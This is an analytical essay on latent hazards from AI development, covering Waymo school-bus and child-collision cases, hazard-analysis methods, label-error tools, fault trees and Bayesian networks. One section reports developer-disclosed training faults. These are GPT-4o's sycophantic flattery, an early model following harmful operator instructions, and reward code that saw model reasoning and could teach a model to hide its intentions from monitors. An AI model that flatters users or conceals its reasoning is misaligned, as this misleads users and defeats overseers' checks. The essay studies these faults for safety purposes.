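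The August release cannot be the whole explanation, because cars kept passing buses after the update. Austin's school district, Austin ISD, counted 19 cases in a letter to Waymo, five of them after the company had written on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one case, a student was still in the road. Some of those five cars may not have had the update yet, since Waymo was still installing it. But Blad reported in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) that Austin had documented 23 cases by late January and said they had continued after the recall. Atlanta's schools had recorded nine cases since May 2025, and any that came before the August release must have had another cause.

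A later case had a different immediate cause, a remote assistant's wrong answer. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes a Waymo car that stopped for a bus in Austin on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus. With the right answer, the car would presumably have stayed stopped, so the assistant's mistake passes the counterfactual test. With a more reliable detector, the car might not have needed the assistant's answer.

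On 6 November 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, began reviewing whether the recall had worked. NHTSA said most of the reported cases had happened after the update was complete, and that it would try to identify their causes. The review covers 2,895 cars, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

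The public record does not show whether training data was at fault. Waymo left "Description of the cause" blank in its recall report. The new method of predicting intentions might have been a retrained model, rewritten code or both. One hint about data comes from *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026), which reports that Waymo met the school district in December to review "data collection of various light patterns and conditions". A company might do this because its training examples lacked some kinds of bus lights, or because it wanted recordings for testing.

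NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) made 12 requests to the company, covering the causes of each incident, the failure mechanisms, every relevant design change since March 2020, and how the cars detect and classify stopped school buses. The letter defines the system under investigation to include its data, but no request mentions training examples or labels. The company could answer every question about causes by describing how the software behaved, without explaining how it came to behave that way.

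### A child outside a school

A collision in California shows how much the assessment of an accident depends on the comparison chosen. On 23 January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. Blad reports that she ran into the road from behind a double-parked car and had minor injuries. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her, and that, according to its model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

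If the model is right, the collision would have been worse with a human driver. But that comparison holds the car's speed before braking fixed, and NHTSA opened an investigation that includes how the cars behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times. A braking car's stopping distance grows with the square of its speed, so braking that slows a car from 17 mph to 6 mph would stop one going about √(17² − 6²), or 16 mph, in the same distance. If the car had been doing 15 mph at the same spot when she appeared, the same braking would have stopped it before it reached her.

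The car may have reacted better than a person would have, but a slightly lower speed might still have prevented the collision. How fast a robotaxi passes a school at drop-off time depends on decisions made in development, but it is not publicly known whether Waymo's engineers programmed that speed or the software learned it from driving examples. The regulator asked for the causal factors in this case too. The public copy of Waymo's reply includes the questions but not the answers, which the company appears to have kept confidential.

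### Asthma and the pneumonia model

Developers sometimes find a latent hazard before anyone uses the model. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, by Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), describes a well-known example. In the 1990s, researchers trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home.

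One of the models was a set of readable rules, including one that said pneumonia patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying. This was true in the data because doctors considered the combination so dangerous that they usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. A hospital that relied on the rule to send asthma patients home would have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

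No label was wrong, because the records correctly showed who had died. The deviation was in the choice of what to predict. The hospital needed to know

P(death | asthma, treatment at home)

but the records could only provide

P(death | asthma, the care that such patients usually received)

Suppose that 5% of asthma patients died under intensive care, that 25% of them would have died at home, and that 10% of other patients died. A model trained on the records would rank the asthma patients as the safest group, although they most needed a hospital bed. An ordinary test would not reveal this, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A model that had learned to treat asthma as a sign of low risk would even score better than one that had not.

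Someone noticed the asthma rule because it was written in plain words and any doctor could see that it was absurd as medical advice. The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which had presumably learned the same pattern in a form that nobody could read. The researchers could have corrected the networks for asthma, but they decided against using them on patients because the networks might have learned similar patterns that no readable rule had exposed. They preferred logistic regression, a simpler and less accurate method that doctors could inspect.

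Caruana and colleagues later trained a more accurate kind of readable model on the records of 14,199 pneumonia patients. It also associated asthma with lower risk, and it did the same for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, probably for the same reason. The model shows each factor's effect in a separate graph, so an expert can find and change a misleading one.

The hospital did not use the neural network, and nobody was hurt. If it had, a doctor might well have overruled advice to send an asthma patient home. But the advice could also have gone unnoticed among many correct recommendations, especially once staff trusted the system. The case is strong evidence that a model can have a dangerous fault despite accurate records and a good test score, but weaker evidence about how often doctors would miss such a fault.

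### Training errors that developers have disclosed

Language-model developers have sometimes published their own accounts of what went wrong in training. In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update within days because it had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered people and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. The company explained the failure that May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

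The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so this signal could favour flattery. Each of the update's changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

The update passed OpenAI's standard evaluations, and the few users who tried it in a trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong. None of the evaluations used to decide on the release measured flattery. The trial was also a poor check on the new reward signal because both depended on what users liked. Testing a pedestrian detector on labels with the same gaps as its training labels has a similar flaw.

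Unlike a crash investigator, OpenAI could test whether the update caused the flattery by restoring the old model. The flattery then subsided, which is strong evidence that the update was responsible but much weaker evidence that the thumbs-up signal in particular was. OpenAI said only that the individual changes may have contributed in combination, and it did not publish a comparison with a model trained without that signal.

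In its 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the safety report published with the model, Anthropic said that early versions had been too willing to follow harmful instructions from the businesses that deploy the model. This was partly because the company had accidentally left out a set of training examples meant to prevent it. Testers noticed the behaviour before release, and the company corrected it.

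Another mistake went unnoticed for longer. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, it disclosed that a technical error had exposed the model's written reasoning to the code that assigns rewards in about 8% of its reinforcement learning episodes. The error had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which were already in use. Developers read a model's reasoning to check for bad intentions, and they try not to reward or punish what it contains because doing so could teach the model to write reasoning that looks acceptable while keeping the same intentions.

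This error closely fits the definition of a latent hazard because it cannot hurt anyone directly but may weaken a safeguard that people rely on. Anthropic was uncertain how much the error had changed the models' reasoning. Finding out would require retraining a model without the error. Even then, the difference might be hard to see, because a model that had learned to hide its intentions could produce the same reassuring text as one with nothing to hide.

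### Data cascades

Most development faults never lead to a public investigation, so one way to learn about them is to ask developers. The main study of this kind is *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the term "data cascade". The researchers interviewed 53 people who built AI systems in India, the United States, and East and West Africa, in fields such as health, farming and conservation.

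Of the 53, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. The table gives the share who had experienced each type.

| Source of the cascade | Share of interviewees |
|---|---|
| The physical world differed from the data | 54.7% |
| Developers lacked expertise in the subject | 43.4% |
| The people collecting the data had conflicting incentives | 32.1% |
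| Organisations documented their data poorly | 20.8% |

Dust, shadows or fingerprints in images could spoil the predictions of a model trained only on clean ones. Such problems could take two or three years to appear, usually after deployment. Conflicting incentives often arose when developers asked nurses or field workers to collect data on top of their normal work, with little extra pay or explanation. Some teams had to collect their data again, and others abandoned their projects.

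These figures show that such problems are common in developers' experience, but they don't measure the share of AI projects affected, because the interviewees were not a random sample and one person may have worked on many projects. The study also relies on the interviewees' own explanations of what went wrong. A developer who finds poor labels after a failure may blame them without training the model on better ones to check. The interviews predate today's large language models, though poor documentation and missing expertise are not specific to any type of model.

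In *Automotive Perception Software Development* (2023), a later interview study, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues asked people in the Swedish car industry why it was so hard to specify the data and labels they needed. The reasons included a lack of good measures of data quality, unclear definitions of a good label, and problems in how carmakers and their suppliers worked together. Under these conditions, a carmaker and a labelling firm could easily have different ideas of who counts as a pedestrian without either noticing.

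### What public records can show about causes

Public records show most clearly what a system did. The Tempe investigators could follow the software's classifications to a tenth of a second because the car had logged them. Records can also show when behaviour changed, as with Waymo's August software release, and which safeguards were missing. Investigators with access to staff and company documents can find management decisions that no log would contain, such as Uber's removal of the second operator.

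It is difficult to show why a learned component produced a particular output. To test whether faulty labels caused a failure, an investigator would have to correct the labels, retrain the model, and run it on the same scene. One retrained model might not be enough, because D'Amour and colleagues found that models trained on identical data can differ by chance. The investigator would need several models trained on the original labels and several on the corrected ones. Normally only the developer has the data and computing power to do this, and after an accident its priority is to fix the problem quickly, often by changing several things at once.

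None of the road cases here includes an official finding that a wrong label or a gap in the training data caused an injury. This is weak evidence that such faults are harmless, because the published documents contain so little about training that they could hardly have revealed one. The clearest accounts of faulty training come from language-model developers, who chose what to disclose. Their examples show that these mistakes happen in well-resourced companies and can reach released models, but not how common they are.

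Regulators could find out more without retraining any models. In the school-bus case, they could ask Waymo how many stopped buses were in its training data, how it instructed labellers to handle flashing lights and stop arms, and whether the data or the instructions changed before the August release.

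## How well hazard analysis finds latent hazards in advance

Before Waymo's cars went on the road, an analyst could have asked how the company instructed its labellers, a question a regulator could also ask afterwards. There is little published evidence on how often analysts find such faults beforehand. Researchers have recorded how long an analysis takes and how many entries it produces, but they have seldom measured what share of the real faults it finds, because that requires already knowing the faults.

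### Four measures of success

A hazard analysis can be judged by whether it finds most of the faults present, whether separate teams produce much the same list, what resources it takes (mainly people's time), and how it affects later failures. The effect on later failures matters most but can take years to show.

A method can do well on some of these measures and badly on others. Suppose two teams each spend an hour on the pedestrian detector, and both write "wrong label" in their tables. They agree, and the work was quick, but the company still doesn't know that its instruction leaves out wheelchair users. Completeness also means little unless we know what share of the entries describe real problems, since a team could find every fault by listing everything imaginable.

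Agreement can help to estimate completeness when nobody has a list of the true faults. Ecologists use the same idea to count fish: they mark one catch, release it, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next. If one team finds *a* faults, another finds *b*, and *m* are on both lists, the second team has found a share *m*/*a* of the first team's faults. If it found the same share of all *N* faults, then

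*b*/*N* ≈ *m*/*a*, so *N* ≈ *ab*/*m*

With 40 faults on one team's list, 30 on the other's and 20 on both, the estimated total is 60. The teams have found 50 between them, so about ten remain to be found.

The estimate assumes that the teams work independently and that all faults are equally hard to find. If both teams believe that the labelling instruction states what the company wants, they might find the same 40 faults. The formula then gives a total of 40, with none left to find, although both teams have missed the wheelchair users.

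### Comparisons by the methods' developers

Qi and colleagues demonstrated HILLS, their guide-word method, only on the underwater robot and did not compare it with any other method. The demonstration shows that analysts can fill in the tables and that some of the entries are sensible. It does not indicate how many faults in the robot's development the tables omit.

They did compare DeepSTPA, their later extension of STPA, with the ordinary version. Qi and colleagues rated both methods on six attributes.

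| Attribute | STPA | DeepSTPA |
|---|---|---|
| Hazards identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Causes identified | Partially | Comprehensively |
| Types of causal factor | Hardware, software | Hardware, software, machine-learning model |
| Phase of the life cycle | Operation | Development and operation |
| Time and cost | Low | High |
| Complexity and difficulty | Low | High |

The DeepSTPA paper concludes that DeepSTPA is more effective for systems with learned components. But this rests on the researchers' own ratings, which are given in words, with no count of the hazards found and no list of true hazards to compare them with. The paper reasons that a larger control diagram contains more commands, and so yields more unsafe control actions, causes and requirements. That is true of any larger diagram, whether or not the extra entries are correct or important.

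The two methods also analysed different systems. The STPA results came from another team's study of an automatic emergency brake, drawn as sensors, a controller and actuators. DeepSTPA analysed a brake controlled by a model that had learned by trial and error. The STPA diagram did not include training, so the first team could hardly have found an incomplete reward function. The comparison does support the narrower claim that analysts who draw the development process can find faults in it that a diagram of the brake alone would not show.

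*Comparison of the HAZOP, FMEA, FRAM, and STPA Methods* (Sun, Li and Zio, 2021) applies the four methods to an emergency brake that detects objects, warns the driver and then brakes. The functional resonance analysis method (FRAM) is used to examine how ordinary variations in linked activities can combine into a dangerous variation. The paper evaluates the methods using a theory of why people accept and use new technology, and discusses each method's advantages and the possibility of combining them. Qi and colleagues cite it to support their choice of HAZOP as the basis for HILLS.

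Engineers' acceptance of a method matters to a company because a method they refuse to use won't find any hazards. But engineers can consider a method clear and convenient without noticing which hazards it missed, so their acceptance is a poor guide to how complete the analysis is.

### Experiments on conventional systems

Evidence from systems without machine learning is somewhat better. In *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2019) applied both methods to the same collision-avoidance system for cars and found that they gave similar results. This is evidence against the view that STPA finds largely different problems than FMEA does, although one case is not enough to rule it out.

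In *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015) had 21 students use three techniques: STPA, FMEA and fault tree analysis, which works backwards from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. The students worked in three groups of seven, and each group used every technique once, each time on a different system: a train door controller, anti-lock brakes, or an aircraft collision-avoidance system. They had two hours of training and two hours of work for each technique, and each group then agreed on a list of software safety requirements.

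| Technique | Recall | Share of requirement types covered | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| STPA | 44.3% | 70% | 116 minutes |
| FMEA | 32.6% | 60% | 94 minutes |
| Fault tree analysis | 23.1% | 30% | 88 minutes |

The differences in recall and time were statistically significant. STPA took longest, but its average recall divided by its average time was still the highest, about 10% above FMEA and 45% above fault trees. The students reported no significant difference in how easy the techniques were to understand or use.

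"Recall" normally means the share of all true items that are found. Here it means the number of requirements found with one technique divided by the total found with all three combined, so requirements that every group missed don't affect it. The three recall figures add up to exactly 100%. Any overlap between groups would push the sum above 100% if duplicates were merged, so either no two groups wrote down the same requirement for the same system, or the total counted duplicates separately. In both cases, each figure is one technique's share of the combined output.

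The experiment's sample was also small, because the 21 participants worked in groups and produced only nine lists, three per technique. The students rated their own experience of safety analysis as low, and their two hours of training were far short of the 40 that Thomas considers necessary for STPA. Practitioners might get better results with any of the techniques. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner had developed software to support STPA, but they did not tell the students what the experiment was testing, which reduces the risk of bias.

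An earlier case study by Leveson, who created STPA, and others compared it with the aviation industry's standard process on an aircraft's wheel brakes. STPA identified hazards that the standard process had omitted, especially ones involving software, human factors and operations. Leveson designed STPA to cover these areas, so the result is plausible, but a comparison by an independent team would have been stronger evidence.

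The most direct evidence of hazard analysis's effect on later failures comes from a Google pilot on the reliability of its services, described in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025). Two engineers working part-time for five months identified defects, and doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

The pilot is a good argument for trying the method, because two part-time engineers cost little compared with four major incidents. But the estimate relies on hindsight. People who know how a service failed can easily recognise the cause in a list of defects, but before the failure somebody would have had to choose that defect from the list and fix it. A stronger test would record the predictions first, then compare later incidents in the analysed services with those in similar services that nobody had analysed.

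### Language models as analysts

A language model can serve as an inexpensive extra analyst and make it easier to repeat an analysis many times. Early trials used ChatGPT. *Can Large Language Models assist in Hazard Analysis?* (2023) had people mark the words in its answers as correct and useful, correct but not useful, or incorrect. Many answers mixed these categories. One test counted an answer as useful if it contained even one useful word, because an analyst can benefit from part of an answer. This is a reasonable test of whether a model can prompt ideas, but a very generous test of accuracy. The study concluded that a person has to check the answers.

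*Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models* (2023), an STPA study led by Qi, similarly judged ChatGPT too unreliable to use alone. It found that the model and people working together could get better results than human experts if the division of work between them was carefully designed.

In a position paper, Hong, Timperley and Kästner used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to help analyse an app that recommends hiking trails. The analysis started from 20 groups of people with an interest in the app and listed 145 possible losses and 1,159 hazards. The model proposed hazards for all the losses in a few minutes, for less than two dollars. It then merged the hazards into 50 under human supervision.

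One of the 50 hazards was that the app might recommend trails in ecologically sensitive areas or in dangerous conditions. The researchers say they would not have anticipated this without a systematic analysis. Another was that the system lacks a central dashboard for monitoring. By Leveson and Thomas's criteria, a missing dashboard is a missing control rather than a hazard, so the count is somewhat inflated. The researchers designed controls for three of the 50 hazards, and they warned that developers may rely too much on the model and do a superficial analysis. The list shows that a model can generate entries easily, but the researchers did not compare it with one made by safety experts, so we don't know how many important hazards the model missed.

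#### Tests against experts

In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave four models the same diagram of an industrial plant's pipes and instruments and compared the resulting HAZOP worksheets with one that experts had prepared. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of the models' scenarios were valid.

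The two results are compatible because worksheets about the same plant share most of their vocabulary. For example, "high flow because the inlet valve sticks open" and "high flow because the inlet valve sticks shut" differ by one word, but only the first makes sense. A high similarity score is therefore weak evidence that an analysis is right. The most productive model wrote about 34 scenarios per worksheet, of which at most 13 would be valid, even at the top of the range. Most of the safeguards the models proposed were procedures, and they varied little. The models included GPT-4o and a smaller version of it. Today's much stronger models would probably do better.

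The most informative evaluation is of the Radiation Planning Assistant, a medical system that contains learned components. It outlines organs and tumours on a scan and plans a patient's radiotherapy. Two earlier FMEAs by experts had listed 68 and 290 potential failures. Nair, Court and colleagues then used four language models to look for more (*Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, 2026). Each member of the team chose a model and wrote their own prompts.

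The models proposed 190 failures. The team rejected 44 as irrelevant or too vague and removed 67 duplicates, which left 79 that the two earlier expert analyses had not listed. Those analyses had therefore found only about 80% of the combined list, and a smaller share of all failures if there are any that neither the experts nor the models found.

Most of the 79 were minor. The experts gave them an average risk priority number of 36 out of 1,000, and only three exceeded 125, the threshold for high risk in an earlier study. All three concerned people's roles. The highest, at 360, was the risk that staff skip their own checks because they assume the software or a colleague has already done them. Two hospital groups in South Africa found these risks plausible but said their own procedures made them less likely.

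The entry with the fourth-highest score, 105, was closer to a latent hazard. It warned that the outlines might be worse for patients of some ethnic groups. The South African users considered this valid and linked it to too little local training of the models, though they expected reviewers to notice the errors. Language models had raised a possible gap in training data that two rounds of expert analysis had not listed, but nobody has reported whether the gap exists.

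The language models were less useful for setting priorities. Their average risk priority number for the same 79 failures was 110, about three times the experts' figure. Part of the difference arose because the team kept the higher score when two models proposed the same failure. The models also rated severity at 7.3 on average, compared with the experts' 4.1. The experts' scores are not necessarily correct, since experts had previously overlooked these failures.

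#### Agreement between models

When several models or human teams analyse the same system, their reported rate of agreement depends heavily on what counts as the same finding. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, built an STPA tool and ran it with models from five companies, obtaining between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. They first compared analyses by matching entries' identifiers, which showed total disagreement when the models had merely used different names for the same controller. Matching by shared words worked better, but for most kinds of entry it gave agreement rates 43 to 61 percentage points lower than matching by meaning.

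For every command in the control diagram, the tool requires the model to consider all four ways the command could be unsafe, or explain why one does not apply. This prevents the model from forgetting a combination. However, the model chooses what to include in the diagram, and if it leaves out labelling, it will miss the labelling instruction, as a human team would. Because the tool fills in every box, an incomplete analysis can also look thorough.

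Tetteh and colleagues also had models analyse the tool itself and counted how many of its 29 safety principles the analysis contained. A strong pair of models found 26 and a weaker pair found 15. This comes closer to testing completeness because there was a known list to check against. But a program scored the analyses by searching for phrases, and it agreed only modestly with a language model judging the same thing (0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The researchers had also derived eight of the principles by applying STPA to tools of this kind, so the list may favour what STPA is good at finding.

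### Software that looks for faulty data

A company can also search the data directly, using simple programs that look for invalid labels or for images that appear in both the training and test sets. These programs are reliable and easy to run, but they find only faults that somebody has written a rule for. They would find nothing in the wheelchair case, because every label that exists is valid.

More advanced tools look for labels that are unlikely according to a model. One common approach is to divide the data into parts, train a model on all but one, and use it to predict the labels in the remaining part. If the model predicts a different label with high confidence, the tool flags the original for a person to check, without having to identify why it might be wrong.

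The accuracy of these tools is easier to measure than that of a hazard analysis because researchers can have people relabel a sample of the data. In the 2026 audit by Penquitt and colleagues, the method that did best on the driving dataset Cityscapes found 44% of the errors, and 28% of its suggestions were right. A reviewer would therefore check about 157 suggestions to correct 44 of every 100 errors, which is a useful result for a few hours of work. No comparison of hazard-analysis methods has produced such figures for a training set.

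#### Why a consistent error escapes

A tool that learns from the company's own labels cannot find the wheelchair error. Those labels have no boxes around wheelchair users, so the model predicts none in unseen images, and the tool finds no mismatch to flag.

A partly consistent error can be worse. Suppose the images contain 1,000 wheelchair users, and a few labellers ignored the instruction to leave wheelchair users out and drew boxes around 100 of them. The model learns from the other 900 that wheelchair users are background, so the labels flagged as suspicious are the 100 correct ones. A person who reviews the flagged boxes might realise what has happened, but a script that deletes them would remove the only correct examples.

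A model trained on other data has a better chance of finding the missing boxes. A general-purpose detector, like the one that did best on Cityscapes, might mark wheelchair users as people, which would show reviewers where boxes are missing. But the reviewers also need the right instructions, because if the company tells them that a pedestrian is somebody on foot, they will reject the detector's suggestion and leave the label as it is.

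A guide-word study can find a labelling error even when the error is perfectly consistent, because the method does not depend on the labels disagreeing with anything. To work out whom the labelling instruction leaves out, someone only has to read a page of text and think about who uses the road, without looking at any images.

Guide words are much less useful for finding scattered mistakes. A team can predict that tired labellers will miss some pedestrians, but not which ones. Error-finding software can identify the missed pedestrians. A company therefore has good reason to apply guide words to the labelling instructions and rules, and error-finding software to the resulting labels.

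The case for guide words here still rests on reasoning about how the method works, not on measurements of how often real teams think of wheelchair users. Researchers could measure this by planting, say, ten faults in a working pipeline, including the wheelchair instruction, a rule that merges the wrong classes, and near-duplicate images in the test set. Several teams of practitioners would then examine the pipeline separately, some using guide words, some an FMEA worksheet, some a control diagram, and some only their own judgement. The last group is essential because careful reading alone might expose the faults. Error-finding software could run on the same data.

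The storyboard analysis by Rismani and colleagues took 30 to 36 hours, so twelve teams working at a similar pace would need about 400 hours in total. The researchers could count the planted faults each team found, the entries that described no real problem, and the overlap between teams. The scores would probably overstate how well every method finds latent hazards, because the researchers can plant only faults they have already thought of.

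## Estimating the chance that a latent hazard ends in a mishap

An analyst who suspects a fault in the labels must help the company decide whether to relabel the images, which depends partly on how likely the fault is to lead to a collision. The 1-to-10 ratings behind a risk priority number only rank failures, so the analyst cannot use them to estimate this probability. With fault trees and Bayesian networks, an analyst can calculate how a deviation in development affects the chance of a mishap, if someone can supply the input probabilities.

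*A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (2022) describes the route from one to the other. Limitations in the training data or the model's structure make the model inadequate in some respect, the inadequacy produces an error, and the error can make the whole system fail. For a single chain of this kind, the calculation is

P(mishap through the fault) = P(fault) × P(miss | fault) × P(collision | miss)

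where the vertical bar means "given". The formula assumes that the fault affects the collision only through the miss. Real systems also have safeguards, so the analyst needs a way to combine several chains.

### Fault trees

A fault tree is a diagram with an unwanted event at the top and its possible causes below. The analyst breaks each cause down further until reaching basic events, such as a failed brake or a missed pedestrian, and assigns a probability to each one. Gates connect the events. Under an AND gate, the upper event happens only if all the events below it happen. Under an OR gate, one is enough. If two independent events have probabilities *a* and *b*, the results are

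AND: *ab*

OR: 1 − (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)

Suppose a car fails to stop for a pedestrian if its brakes fail or both of its detectors miss the person. The main detector misses with probability 0.002 and the backup with probability 0.1, so the AND gate gives 0.0002. If the brakes fail with probability 0.00001, the OR gate gives about 0.00021. Nearly all the risk comes from the detectors, so better brakes would barely reduce it.

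The company can also use the same tree from the top down. If it can tolerate a total chance of only 0.0001, it can look for detector miss rates that meet this limit.

### A reliability target for an underwater robot

Dong and colleagues use fault trees in this downward direction for their inspection robot. They first turn the HAZOP results into chains of events, because a deviation can have several causes and consequences and is therefore difficult to convert directly into a tree. The first event in each chain becomes a basic event, such as a particular kind of misclassification or a propeller failure, and the last becomes the top event, such as a collision. The analysts then try different combinations of component failure rates until they find a practical one that keeps the top event within its limit. The misclassification rate in that combination becomes the detector's target.

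Somebody has to choose the limit for the top event. French railway law requires a new system to be at least as safe as comparable existing ones, while British practice is to reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable. Dong and colleagues favour comparison with human performance, but they lacked the data to set a numerical target for the robot.

The robot's detector had an average precision of 0.917 on test images. Average precision is a score from 0 to 1 that reflects both missed objects and false reports. After adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the model, the score fell to 0.854. For the docking cage alone, it fell from 0.911 to 0.715.

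Average precision is not the probability of an event, so it cannot go into a fault tree. Dong and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that the model misclassifies a random input. They divide the possible inputs into small regions and calculate

λ = Σ *w*ᵢλᵢ

where λᵢ is the chance of an error in region *i* and *w*ᵢ is the share of real inputs that fall there. By this measure, adversarial training made the underwater detector more reliable, although its average precision had fallen. The measure counts errors on slightly altered images as well as on the originals.

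The weights matter for latent hazards because the same fault can be more dangerous in one place than in another. The detector that missed 0.6% of pedestrians when 1% of them used wheelchairs would miss 3% outside a hospital where 5% do.

However, the estimate relies on labels. Dong and colleagues take the correct answer for a region from the labelled data in it, or from the model's majority prediction if the region has no data. They acknowledge that relying on the model's prediction is a strong assumption where the model performs very badly. A systematic label error undermines both methods, because the labels and the model's predictions can both give the same wrong answer.

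### Two detectors with the same faulty labels

A fault tree can also be wrong even if all its rates are correct, because its basic events may not be independent. Suppose the car company trains its backup detector on the same labels as the main one. It believes there is a 5% chance that these labels have a fault that makes both detectors more likely to miss a pedestrian. Once we know whether the fault is present, the two misses are independent.

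| | Fault present | Fault absent |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of this case | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| Main detector misses | 0.02 | 0.001 |
| Backup misses | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Both miss | 0.01 | 0.0001 |

The last row is the product of the two rows above it. The overall chance that both detectors miss is

0.05 × 0.01 + 0.95 × 0.0001 = 0.000595

An analyst who knows only each detector's overall miss rate would calculate

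main: 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.001 = 0.00195

backup: 0.05 × 0.5 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.12

both: 0.00195 × 0.12 = 0.000234

This estimate is too low by a factor of about 2.5. When the main detector misses somebody, the chance that the labels are faulty rises from 5% to 51%, which raises the backup's chance of missing the same person from 12% to 31%.

Engineers call the label fault a common cause. They know to look for shared parts, such as a power supply that feeds both detectors. But the labels connect the detectors only through development, so a diagram of the car's hardware could show separate cameras, processors and power supplies with no connection between them. The analysis has to include development to reveal the link.

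An analyst can add the fault in the labels to a fault tree, beneath both detectors. But the inputs to an ordinary gate fully determine its output, and this fault only makes a miss more likely, so the tree needs extra events to represent the effect.

### Bayesian networks

A Bayesian network handles such partial effects. Each uncertain quantity is a node, and an arrow from one node to another means that the second depends directly on the first. The arrows must not form a loop. Each node has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the nodes that point to it.

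The example needs only three nodes, with arrows from "label fault" to "main detector misses" and "backup misses". The table above supplies all the probabilities. To find the chance of any combination, the analyst multiplies one entry from each node's table:

P(fault, main misses, backup misses) = P(fault) × P(main misses | fault) × P(backup misses | fault)

The network can also be used to infer causes from effects. If both detectors miss the same person, the chance that the labels are faulty is 0.0005/0.000595, or 84%. Investigators could use this figure to decide whether to examine the labels or the cameras first.

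Analysts can start from a fault tree they already have. In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (2025), Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance turn each event in a tree into a node and each gate into a probability table. In their example, the obstacle detector of a self-parking car, they add nodes for the model's uncertainty and the completeness of its training data, and the car updates the result as it detects rain, fog or darkness. The method is a proof of concept, and experts supply many of the initial probabilities.

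Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance measure completeness as the share of samples that show the relevant scenarios. In the wheelchair case, adding street images with wheelchair users would raise this measure even if the labels omitted all of those users. The network would therefore also need a node for label accuracy, which they mention as a possible extension.

The arrows need to run from cause to effect if the team wants to predict what a repair would do. *Causal Bayesian Networks for Data-driven Safety Analysis of Complex Systems* (Gansch, Putze and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented example of a camera that misses 5.5% of objects. It misses fewer in bright scenes, but only because bright scenes are usually sunny. Engineers who brighten every image because of this correlation raise the miss rate to 5.66%. If they draw the arrows from cause to effect, the network shows that medium brightness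 is best, and using it lowers the rate to 5.39%.

#### The network in HILLS

In 2022, Qi and colleagues published a fragment of a Bayesian network for HILLS. It covers several security threats at the development level and inside the model. The arrows run from each threat to its causes and from the causes to possible mitigations. A threat can have causes at both levels, and a single mitigation can address two causes.

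The probabilities in the fragment are illustrative, not measured. Qi and colleagues suggest a probability of 100% for threats with no incoming arrows. This is reasonable for comparing defences, where the question is what would happen if somebody attacked. But estimating the chance of a mishap also requires the probability of an attack, and the fragment has no path up to the level of the whole system.

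Extending it upwards would be difficult because, as Qi and colleagues point out, the higher levels contain abstract concepts that are hard to express as variables. Choosing the structure and the numbers would require expert knowledge and the agreement of everyone with a stake in the system. Qi and colleagues conclude that how to apply such networks in HILLS "remains an open challenge".

### Can a development fault have a probability?

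A finished set of labels either has a particular fault or does not, so in the worked example the chance that both detectors miss is either 0.01 or 0.0001. The calculated 0.000595 is not the true rate in either case. The 5% reflects the company's uncertainty about whether its labels have the fault, whereas the failure rate of a brake describes how often brakes fail.

This affects the results because every car in the fleet depends on the same labels. Over 1,000 encounters with pedestrians, the company should expect about 0.6 double misses. If each encounter carried an independent risk of 0.000595, the chance of at least one double miss would be 45%. The actual chance is only 14%, but if the labels are faulty, the company should expect about ten double misses. The average doesn't show this small chance of a series of accidents, so the company should also look separately at what happens if the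 labels are faulty and if they are sound.

People who accept such probabilities reply that a number can usefully express a degree of belief. A patient either has a disease or does not, yet a doctor can reasonably put the chance at 5% and order a test. The company can use its 5% in the same way to decide whether an audit of the labels is worth doing. If the audit rules out the fault, the chance of a double miss falls to 0.0001, about a sixth of the original estimate.

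#### Where the numbers come from

The objection that nobody can check the experts' estimates is harder to answer. Gansch and colleagues consider expert probabilities prone to bias, so they prefer to have experts draw the arrows and to estimate the probabilities from data. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) found that tracing faults in development to their consequences for a system's safety was "intractable in practice" because training is opaque and complex, so it traced their effects on intermediate properties of the model instead.

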